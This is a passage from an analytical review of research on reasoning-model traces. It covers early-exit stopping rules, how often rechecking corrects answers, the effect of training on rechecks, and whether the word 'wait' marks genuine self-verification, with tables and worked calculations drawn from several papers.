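The entropy study also relied on hindsight. For their main GPQA results, Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which at least 80% of the sampled answers were right by the end of the trace. Without this filter, their stopping rule was no more efficient than a fixed token limit. On questions the model couldn't solve, the entropy never settled, so the rule used the whole budget. On others, accuracy fell as the model kept reasoning, and the rule either stopped after the best point or didn't stop at all. In real use, the rule would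 have to handle all of these questions, since nobody could remove the unsolved ones in advance.

### What a redundant ending says about the causes

Suppose that, despite these problems, a researcher shows that removing the last 45% of each trace in a set changes none of the answers. Then neither the rechecks in that part nor the forward passes that produced them affected the results, so the finding is equally strong evidence against late checking and against late computation.

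It also leaves open what made the first 55% useful. Two traces could both settle on the right answer halfway through, one because the model carried out every step correctly the first time, and the other because it caught an early mistake shortly before the halfway point. Cutting both traces in half would give the same result, although only the second depended on a check. A researcher would have to edit the first half to tell them apart.

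Average curves can mislead in a similar way. The gradual rise on GPQA could come from steady progress on each question, or from one sudden jump to the answer on each question, at a different point each time. The serial-computation explanation predicts such jumps when the model writes down the last intermediate result it needs, so only the curves for individual questions can test it.

### Hard problems and premature exits

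When stopping rules fail, it is often on questions the model would have gotten right had it continued. Min and colleagues applied two common rules to finished traces. One stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer exceeds 95%, where confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. The other stops after three identical trial answers in a row. On average, the answer at the first stopping point was wrong 44% of the time with the confidence rule and 64% with the agreement rule.

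On some of those questions, the full trace also ended with a wrong answer. But in 42% of the confidence rule's failures and 55% of the agreement rule's, the full trace went on to reach the right answer. The figures were 57% and 66% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the most accurate of the models whose scores appear below or in the paper's main comparison.

Min and colleagues say the model would have corrected itself in these cases, but their data don't establish this. The program made the model give trial answers before it had finished reasoning, and the model may never have reached or written those answers on its own. A model interrupted halfway through a calculation has to guess, so if it later reaches the right answer, it may only have finished the calculation.

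The next table shows accuracy and token savings, in per cent, for three stopping rules that Min and colleagues ran on Qwen3-30B. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and DEER stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. PUMA, the researchers' own method, uses a small model to detect steps that repeat earlier ones, and then usually stops only if the trial answer is both confident and stable.

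| Rule | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | OlympiadBench | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 94.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Answer Convergence | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 90.9 |
| DEER | 94.8 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 22.4 |
| PUMA | 94.2 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 28.2 |

The model solved 50 of the 60 AIME problems with full traces and none with Answer Convergence. The rule removed more than 90% of the tokens on both exams, so it must often have stopped the model at a repeated guess rather than a conclusion. Most of the derivation was probably missing from what remained. The model therefore needed the later text, but this result doesn't show how much of that text it needed for checking.

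PUMA's results suggest that a careful stopping rule can remove repetitive text with little loss of accuracy. Across all five models, it cut tokens by 26%, and average accuracy rose slightly. When the researchers let PUMA check at every step whether to stop, including steps that added something new, a 7B distilled model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. That version also cut more text, 46% instead of 36%, so the drop is not due only to where it cut.

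With PUMA, the 7B model's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. But this average gives each 30-problem AIME exam the same weight as a much larger benchmark, and solving four more AIME problems accounts for more than the whole increase. On OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for this model, 0.9 for an 8B Llama model and 2.7 for Qwen3-30B. The average can stay the same or rise even when a model fails a few more of the problems that need a long trace.

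DEER's accuracy losses are surprisingly small given the results of the test on finished traces. For Qwen3-30B, that test implies that stopping at 95% confidence would turn a right answer into a wrong one about a fifth of the time, but DEER's average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This may be partly because DEER tests for an exit at fewer points, and possibly also because the model carries on reasoning after the exit.

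### Reasoning after the end-of-thinking token

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied what four models wrote after an early-exit rule inserted the end-of-thinking token. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in the space meant for its answer and later generated a second end-of-thinking token. When the rule was DEER, this happened in 34% of responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, in 16% from a 14B distilled model, and in about 2% or less from the other two models. The researchers didn't see it when a model ended its own reasoning.

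The behaviour became more common as the rule removed more reasoning. For the 14B distilled model on MATH-500, it was rare when DEER cut less than 20% of the trace and occurred in about 40% of cases when it cut more than 90%. The text before the second token also tended to be longer when the rule removed more (correlation 0.67). Almost all of the occurrences of "Wait" were in that text. The model seems to have resumed the reasoning that the rule cut off.

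Koh and colleagues then discouraged this continued reasoning by strengthening later tokens' attention to the inserted end-of-thinking token. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Among the 178 responses from the 14B model that had continued reasoning, correct answers fell from 155 to 135. Accuracy on the other responses rose slightly on every benchmark, so the intervention was not harmful in general. Some of the continued reasoning had evidently made up for what the early exit removed, though the experiment doesn't distinguish checking from finishing a derivation.

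If an experiment cuts a trace and then lets the model write freely, the model may keep its accuracy because it didn't need the missing text or because it wrote a replacement. Boppana and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only one token for a forced answer. Wang and colleagues added "Final answer:" to prevent further thinking.

The token savings can also be misleading. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average trace shrank from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, a saving of 44%, but its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%. When Koh and colleagues made QwQ skip the trace entirely, its answers averaged 4,794 tokens, almost as long as the traces it had skipped. The small drop in accuracy, from 83.1% to 79.7%, therefore doesn't show that the model hardly needed to reason.

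## How often does rechecking correct an answer?

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found every candidate answer in finished traces from eight reasoning models and counted how often a right one replaced a wrong one. This is a more direct way to learn what the text was doing than early exits, which only show how much of it a model could have done without.

### Counting the corrections

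The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included versions of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Each produced 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC, an easier competition whose top scorers qualify for AIME. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each trace and listed every line that stated a candidate answer or was a trivial step away from one, such as taking a remainder. A rule-based program then compared each candidate with the correct answer, so GPT-OSS-120B did not have to solve the problem or judge the answer.

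Kang and colleagues count everything between one candidate answer and the next as a recheck. Over 90% of these rechecks confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Four people reviewed the extractor's work on 100 traces and accepted about 94% of its 426 candidates. They saw only the lines it had picked, so the 94% doesn't account for candidates it missed. A bigger problem is that the extractor was told to record an answer each time the model restated it, so "the sum is 38" followed by "so the answer is 38" would count as a confirmatory recheck. Among passages that actually re-examine an answer, the confirmatory share is probably lower than 90%, but measuring the difference would require a recount.

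The corrective share is also low because most first candidates were already right, and rechecking a right answer cannot correct it. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the first candidate was right between 61.5% and 89.1% of the time, depending on the model. The rate at which wrong candidates are followed by right ones is more informative. Kang and colleagues report a rate between 3.6% and 5.9% for two smaller models they trained. Restatements lower this rate too, but it is still low.

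### Accuracy before and after rechecking

Comparing the first candidate answer with the final answer avoids the problem of restatements. The text after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points on average. Kang and colleagues report that this text made up 16.8–47.8% of all tokens, but the average token counts they list give a share of about 15–41%.

These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of figures give accuracy in per cent, and the next two give changes in percentage points. For the "loss" column, the researchers did a separate run and ended each trace at its first candidate.

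| Benchmark | First candidate | Final answer | Gain after first candidate | Loss when stopped there | Candidates per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers fell from 7.8% to 2.6%. If those figures are right, the later text removed two-thirds of the errors, which is evidence against describing rechecking as mostly wasted. On AIME 2024, however, the later text removed about one error in fifty.

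Scoring may account for part of this difference. AIME answers are whole numbers, but answers in MATH-500 and OlympiadBench can also be expressions, intervals or several values at once. The extractor could more easily record only part of such an answer, and the program would mark it wrong even if the model had already solved the problem. The "loss" column supports this suspicion. If the later text really added 7.6 points on OlympiadBench, removing it should have lowered the score by about as much, but the score fell by only 3.3 points.

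On AIME 2024 the mismatch is reversed. First candidates were almost as accurate as final answers, yet stopping there lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Kang and colleagues had trained a small model to detect candidates during generation, one sentence at a time. It probably misclassified some intermediate results as answers and cut off the derivation. If so, the loss overstates how much the rechecks helped.

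Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. The researchers then added a second small model that uses only the question to predict whether rechecking is likely to correct anything. If it is, the trace can continue to its third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of tokens, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. The paper describes this as a drop within 2.9%, which is an average across the benchmarks. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 5.0 points, and the number of wrong answers across the benchmarks rose by about a fifth.

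### When a check pays

Whether a check raises accuracy depends on how well the model notices errors and on what it does after it thinks it has found one. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, and define four rates:

- the detection rate h, the chance that the check flags a wrong answer
- the repair rate r, the chance that the model replaces a flagged wrong answer with the right one
- the false-alarm rate f, the chance that the check flags a right answer
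- the spoiling rate b, the chance that the model gives up a flagged right answer for a wrong one

The change in accuracy from one check is then

gain = (1 − p)hr − pfb

The earlier inequality for forced continuation used one rate for each direction. Its a corresponds to hr, and its b corresponds to the product fb here.

A hypothetical check with h = 0.3, r = 0.5, f = 0.05 and b = 0.4 misses most errors and fixes only half of those it finds. If the model starts at 80% accuracy, the check corrects 3.0% of all answers and spoils 1.6%, for a gain of 1.4 points. If the model starts at 30%, it corrects 10.5% and spoils 0.6%, for a gain of 9.9 points. Above a starting accuracy of about 88%, the same check spoils more answers than it corrects.

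The example assumes that the model checks equally well on easy and hard problems, which is probably too generous. A model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise a wrong solution, or to find a better one if it does. If h falls to 0.1 and r to 0.2 at 30% accuracy, the gain shrinks from 9.9 points to 0.8. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B repaired a much larger share of its errors on MATH-500 than on AIME, even if scoring exaggerates the difference.

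### A weak checker can be enough

A theorem on self-verifying reflection gives a surprisingly mild condition for checking to help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, consider a model that works as follows:

1. It proposes the next step of a solution.
2. It labels the step right or wrong.
3. If the label is "wrong", it discards the step and tries again from the same point. Otherwise it moves on.

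In a simplified version of this process with no limit on attempts, checking raises accuracy if and only if the model flags wrong steps at a higher rate than right ones (h > f). This is also the first of the two conditions for a genuine check.

The result follows from the share of accepted steps that are right. If p is now the chance that a proposed step is right, this share is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h))

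If a model gets a step right with probability p, and a checker rejects a fraction h of wrong steps and a fraction f of right ones, then redoing each rejected step until one passes gives an accuracy of p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]. This is higher than p whenever h is larger than f. With p = 0.8, h = 0.3 and f = 0.05, accuracy per step rises from 80% to 84.4%. The chance of getting all ten steps of a problem right then rises from about 11% to 18%, if the steps are independent, even though the checker misses 70% of the errors.

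The same checker gained only 1.4 points in the earlier example, compared with 4.4 points per step here, because the two cases differ in what happens after it flags a step. In the theorem, each retry is a fresh attempt with an 80% chance of success, and the model retries until an attempt passes. A flagged wrong step therefore ends up right about 84% of the time, and a correct step flagged by mistake usually ends up right too. A reasoning model can rarely start afresh, because its faulty attempt stays in the text and the misunderstanding behind it may well return. Yu and colleagues also analyse a case in which a rejected attempt suggests that the problem is too hard for the model, and there the limit on false rejections is stricter.

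False rejections also use up attempts. With a limited budget, a checker that rejects many correct steps can be worse than one that lets errors through.

Yu and colleagues tested the process on very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million weights, which learned multiplication and Sudoku without any natural language. Checking generally improved accuracy when the models rejected few correct steps. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then made the multiplication models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, so they became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. It is unclear how far these results carry over to large language models, but the theorem shows that rechecks can be useful without being very accurate, as long as the model does better after a check flags an error.

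### Choosing which rechecks to keep

If a few rechecks provide most of the benefit, a program might be able to remove the others with little computation. Long and colleagues tried this with rechecks of intermediate results, which often occur well before the model reaches a candidate answer. They collected about 10,000 rechecks from traces on older competition problems and had GPT-5 label each as necessary or unnecessary, depending on whether the recheck found an error. When the model begins a new recheck, a small classifier detects it, and the program looks up the 30 past cases with the most similar mathematics. If more than 80% of these were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking.

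The researchers compared this selective method with suppressing every recheck they detected. The table shows the changes in accuracy (in percentage points) and length (in per cent) from ordinary reasoning, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, all suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Length, all suppressed | Length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −11.4 | −8.6 |
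| DeepSeek-7B (distilled) | −2.5 | −0.9 | −11.0 | −7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −8.9 |

The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from total suppression on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

The two small improvements could easily be noise, since accuracy on individual benchmarks moved by as much as four points in either direction. The comparison between the two methods is more convincing, because selective suppression was more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark while keeping only about 3–4% more of the original text. Those extra tokens may contain most of the rechecks that matter, but the selective method also interrupted the model less often, and interruptions may themselves do harm. Suppressing an equal number of rechecks at random would show whether past experience identifies the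 useful ones.

Even total suppression lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points on average. Long and colleagues did not suppress the passages in which a model rethinks its strategy, and they suggest this is why their method loses less accuracy than stopping at the first answer. Their method also removes much less text, so the two methods aren't directly comparable.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder filter, based only on a recheck's opening word, in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They blocked "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability, because rechecks that merely affirm earlier text tend to begin with such low-probability words. This shortened output by 8.4–18.7% in five models, with nearly the same accuracy.

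### Why the first solution tends to be best

A model that already has a complete solution often goes on to try another method. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Among cases where at least one solution was wrong, only the later one was right 0.9–7.1% of the time, only the first was right 13.0–21.2% of the time, and both were wrong 75.4–82.8% of the time.

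The paper gives 21.2% as the highest chance that later solutions mislead a model whose first solution was right. This figure is too high because it leaves out cases in which the model kept its right answer. The omission doesn't affect the repair rate, which is the share of wrong first solutions that the model later corrects, because all the omitted cases began with a right answer. That rate is about 1–8%, close to the 3.6–5.9% that Kang and colleagues measured.

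Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness of later solutions to the way errors spread. They used strong language models to mark the errors in Qwen3-8B's traces and link each one to the earlier error that caused it. The linked errors form trees, which they collectively call a "forest of errors". On AIME 2025, first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. On MATH-500, first solutions averaged 3.9 trees and later ones 5.6. Correcting the error at the root of a tree slowed the appearance of new errors, but correcting only the errors it caused did not.

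They also inserted prompts that pointed out an early error. While still on its first solution, the model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it mostly edited the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%), or changed nothing (31.1%). The theorem's assumption of fresh retries is so favourable partly because a model seems to be committed to its earlier mistakes by the time it begins another solution.

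The error counts call for some caution because they imply roughly 22 errors per first solution on MATH-500, where the model answers about 96% of questions correctly. Most of the marked errors can't have affected the answer, and some may not have been errors.

When Jiang and colleagues removed later solutions, those solutions also looked less harmful. In one test, a program ended the trace when sampled answers to four differently worded prompts agreed. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in any of seven models on five benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B used 38% fewer tokens on AIME 2024. If later solutions regularly misled the models, removing them should have raised accuracy more. Steering the first solution away from likely errors, while keeping the later ones, raised Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 70.0% to 73.8%. Some of these scores can't be averages of three runs on 30 problems, the procedure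 described in the paper, so the exact values may be unreliable. They still suggest that later solutions are mostly unnecessary and that improving the first solution helps more than removing later ones.

### What rechecks contribute to training

Training on traces with more rechecks improves a model, even though rechecks rarely correct an answer. Kang and colleagues took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B wrote for the same set of problems, and kept those that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, they inserted the end-of-thinking token and had the model that wrote the trace give a final answer. Fewer than 0.5% of these answers differed from the candidate at the cut.

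Each set had 28 million tokens, so sets with longer traces covered fewer questions. The set cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 questions, and the set cut at the first covered 6,754. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every set.

Training on the longest versions of traces from Qwen3-8B gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. The trained models wrote 5,636 more tokens per trace after their first candidate answer, while the text before it stayed about the same length. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers.

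Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecks are useful in training because they contain further derivations. Seeing several routes to the same result would help a model find a good route on new problems. Correction may still be teachable, though. Every trace in every training set ended with the right answer, including those cut at the first candidate answer, so the data contained few corrections to imitate.

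To address that objection, the researchers ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a correction and a trace in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training set from 0% to 100%. Training on more corrections had no consistent effect on the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one, and accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points for either model.

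The researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found a similar result. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 in the 32B model, while the contribution of later text grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues found that teaching small transformers to label steps as right or wrong often improved the steps themselves, even with checking switched off during the test. Learning to check can therefore make a model better at solving problems without making its checks correct more answers.

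### Checks that find nothing

Rechecks can be genuine even if most of them confirm the original answer, since a genuine check leaves a right answer unchanged. Similarly, a software test that nearly always passes is useful if it would probably fail on faulty code.

By the same reasoning, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, passing a recheck with the rates from the invented example raises that chance to 84.4%, the same figure as for accepted steps in the theorem. If the check detected 90% of errors, a pass would raise it to 97%. If the check flagged right and wrong answers equally often, a pass would leave it at 80%. The low repair rates limit how effective real rechecks can be, since they mean that models either miss most of their errors or notice them and fail to fix them.

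The way models distribute their rechecks is harder to defend, because many reasoning models seem to recheck more on easier problems, where they are less likely to be wrong. Six of the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied stated more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. In all four models that Long and colleagues studied, comments on the model's own reasoning made up a larger share of steps on MATH-500 than on either AIME exam.

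This pattern is weaker than it first appears. Rechecking took a larger share of the easy traces mainly because their derivations were much shorter. Measured in tokens, all eight models that Kang and colleagues tested wrote more after the first candidate on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500, with Qwen3-8B averaging 3,676 and 2,345. Checks on easy problems also take little computation, and a model may be better at them.

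Repetition is a stronger reason to doubt that later rechecks add much. Suppose a model rechecks an answer six times, and each recheck has an independent 30% chance of catching an error. The first five would catch 83% of errors, leaving few for the sixth. If the rechecks aren't independent, because the model goes through the same reasoning each time, the sixth will tend to miss whatever the first five missed.

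An early guess may be one cause of these repeated checks. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' immediate guesses, made without reasoning, with the answers they reached by reasoning. Traces were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger disagreements, in three models and on three tasks. To test whether the question was reviving the guess, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14B distilled model had reached its first answer. The text after that point shrank by 31–53%, and accuracy changed little. On AIME 2024, the immediate guesses were right on at most one problem in thirty, so almost every correct derivation will conflict with the guess, and the conflict is hardly any evidence of an error.

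## Does writing "wait" show that a model is checking?

Researchers often look for checking by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in reasoning traces. Counting is quick and doesn't require anyone to interpret the text, but it measures checking only if the words accompany actual checks. The words and the checks could be connected in three ways, none of which implies the others, so researchers have to test each separately. Planting errors tests whether a model writes "wait" more often after an error than after a correct step. Inserting the word tests whether it causes the model to revise what it has written. Removing the word tests whether the model needs it to reach its usual accuracy.

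### Higher accuracy without the word

The word became well known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the model began to write "wait" and similar words several times more often, which led to reports that it had learned to re-evaluate its own work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning usually produces the word. They examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. The base models almost never wrote "wait".

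In 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. Median accuracy gain on the same test across all 18 runs was 42.9 points, or about 41 when recalculated from the listed scores. Some of this improvement has little to do with reasoning. One 32B model rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt format.

It is more informative to compare the finished models. Three of them come from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

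| Model | Training after the base | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4 | under 0.01 |
| R1-distilled 32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 89.5 | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero scored about 90% on MATH-500 while writing "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. At the distilled model's rate, it would have written the word more than 7,000 times. MATH-500 is too easy to show whether a model can also do without the word on the hard problems where longer traces help most.

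The count also doesn't show that Open-Reasoner-Zero never checks its work. Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", and found that none had replaced "wait". In three runs of their own, "however" accounted for nearly all uses of the sentence openers on their list. A sentence that begins with "however" may well correct an earlier step, but we can't determine that by counting words.

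The exception among the 18 runs was a 4B model that began writing "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin a self-correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had already seen reasoning traces, though its developers' report leaves this unclear. Other models picked up the word from their training data. Of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. The other tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from every stage of training, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens at the stage when they added reasoning traces to the data.

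Kou and colleagues also taught a 1.5B model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with the word. The fine-tuned model wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur once in 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Responses had also become much shorter, because nearly half had been hitting the token limit and earning no reward. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment with a higher limit. The word disappeared again and accuracy still rose, from 43.9% to 68.2%, so the model didn't need to write "Wait" to improve.

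Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on OLMo-3 RL-Zero, which its developers trained directly from the base model. Its rate of "wait" rose from 5.1 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same base model, without a penalty for drifting from it, the rate fell slightly. A rise in "wait" during training may therefore reflect the starting model and the training recipe as much as any new ability to check.

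### How often the word follows an error

To find out whether "wait" has any connection with errors, Kou and colleagues used a planted-error test:

1. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
2. They had the model continue both versions.
3. They recorded whether "wait" or another revision word appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate is the share of faulty versions after which the word appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions after which it appears. Neither is enough alone. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate and tell us nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into two separate measures:

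d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity d′ is zero if the model is equally likely to write the word after right and wrong steps, and grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion c describes how readily the model writes the word overall, and is positive if it writes the word sparingly and negative if it writes it freely.

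Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the planted errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. The z values for these rates are −0.073 and −0.845. Their difference gives d′ = 0.77, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives c = 0.46. The table compares these figures with those for the final RL-Zero model and adds the results for the whole list of revision words. The two approximate hit rates are calculated from the published values of d′ and c.

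| OLMo-3 RL-Zero | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", before training | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait", after training | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any revision word, before | about 57 | 34.7 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any revision word, after | about 78 | 37.8 | 1.09 | −0.24 |

Training strengthened the link between these words and errors, and it also made the model use the words more readily. Kou and colleagues had predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as the model used it more, much as a phrase loses its meaning through overuse, but they report that it did not.

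Even so, most uses of the word would follow correct steps, because correct steps are more common. Suppose that one step in ten contains an error. In 100 steps, the final model would write "wait" after about 7 of the 10 wrong steps and 23 of the 90 right ones. A step followed by "wait" would therefore have about a 24% chance of being wrong, compared with about 4% for a step without it. Before training, the figures would be 21% and 7%.

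Real errors may be harder to notice than planted ones. The planted errors were all arithmetic slips, whereas a model's own mistake often comes from a misunderstanding that it still has when it rechecks its work. The test also recorded only whether "wait" appeared, so the hit rate doesn't measure how often the model went on to fix the step.

The meaning of "wait" also varies between models. In two other versions of OLMo-3, which were trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other, while c changed only slightly. A program that treats each "wait" as a fixed amount of doubt would need separate calibration for every model and for different stages of its training.

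OLMo-3 used "wait" differently after RL-Zero training. On one problem that it solved both before and after, the earlier trace contains "wait" 10 times in about 2,200 tokens, including "Wait, is that correct?" The later trace contains it 36 times in about 2,800 tokens, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The 2 was not wrong, and rewriting it as a fraction doesn't check anything. Across all the traces, the average sentence beginning with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, which leaves less room for a check in the sentence itself.

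### Inserting "Wait" after a correct step

If writing "wait" causes checking, inserting it into a trace should make the model revise more often. Appending "Wait" when a model tries to stop doesn't test this properly, since it also lengthens the trace. Kou and colleagues instead inserted words mid-trace at 300 points where the preceding step was correct and the model had originally carried on without revising it. They compared "Wait," with "Next,", which interrupts the text in the same place but doesn't suggest a mistake. A small language model that couldn't see the inserted word then judged whether the next three sentences revised the step.

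According to this judge, before RL-Zero training OLMo-3 revised the step 5.0% of the time after "Next," and 11.7% of the time after "Wait,". After training, the figures were 5.5% and 20.8%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,". The difference between "Next," and "Wait," was even larger, at 36 percentage points, in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which never writes "wait" on its own. Learning from ordinary text what tends to follow "wait" may be enough to produce this effect.

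The researchers nevertheless call the experiment inconclusive, because neither of their measures of revision proved reliable. The judge recognised only 27% of the revisions that a panel of human annotators found among 40 of the continuations. A second judge put the final difference at about 6 points instead of 15. The other measure, a program that looked for a changed numerical value, found no more changes after "Wait," than after "Next,". But when another language model reviewed 50 of the changes the program had flagged, it confirmed only five.

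In another audit, the same small judge got the direction of a trend wrong. The panel's labels on 60 sentences implied that revisions grew from 1.3% to 15.9% of OLMo-3's sentences during training, while the judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A different judge agreed with the panel about the direction. Much of the research on rechecks depends on labels from language models, so results that haven't been compared with human labels deserve some caution.

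Even better measurements would not show whether "Wait," helps a model find mistakes, because every inserted "Wait," came after a correct step, where a recheck can at most confirm the step. Researchers would also have to insert it after planted errors and count how many the model corrects.

### A check that doesn't use the word

The clearest example of a genuine check comes from a model that doesn't use "wait" to check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries different combinations, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20.

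Because the prompt contains the target, Lee and colleagues expected the model to check each result by looking back at the target. They searched for attention heads that gave the target at least 10% of their attention when the model reached the right result, and found 33 among the model's 576. They then switched off all 33 on 300 puzzles the model had previously solved. In nearly every case, the model labelled the correct combination as a failure and went on searching. Switching off just three of the heads had almost the same effect.

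This is much stronger evidence of checking than a word like "wait" in the trace. The model's label normally depends on whether the attempt reaches the target, and the label determines whether the model stops or continues, so this meets both conditions for a genuine check. The experiment also shows which parts of the model the check depends on. However, Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and turning off other small sets of heads could also disable the check.

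Checking is unusually easy in CountDown because the model only has to compare its result with the target number in the prompt. The prompt for a proof or a physics problem rarely includes the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that models use similar internal signals when checking against general knowledge, but they didn't test this.

They also repeated the experiment on a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after showing it five examples of the puzzle in the same format. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and the damage was usually temporary. The model labelled a correct solution as a failure, then continued with a sentence such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Here "wait" did introduce a genuine check that overturned the wrong label. The smaller model had checked the same kind of result inside brackets.

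### Before and after the model finds the answer

The same model can also use the word for different purposes within a trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) first compared traces that ended in right and wrong answers. In a 32B model distilled from R1, the average probability of "wait" at the start of a new paragraph was 15.4% in the right traces and 25.8% in the wrong ones. Like a long trace, the word probably indicates that the model was having difficulty. Anyone who took frequent "waits" as a sign of careful reasoning would tend to prefer the wrong traces.

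They then looked at where the word occurs in traces that reach the right answer. They forced early exits at many points in each trace and calculated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This probability often rose suddenly. They defined the jump as the point with the largest difference between the average of the four measurements before it and the average of the four after it. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". Before the jump, the word often introduced a new consideration, as in "Wait, but in this case". Afterwards, it typically came with an offer to double-check.

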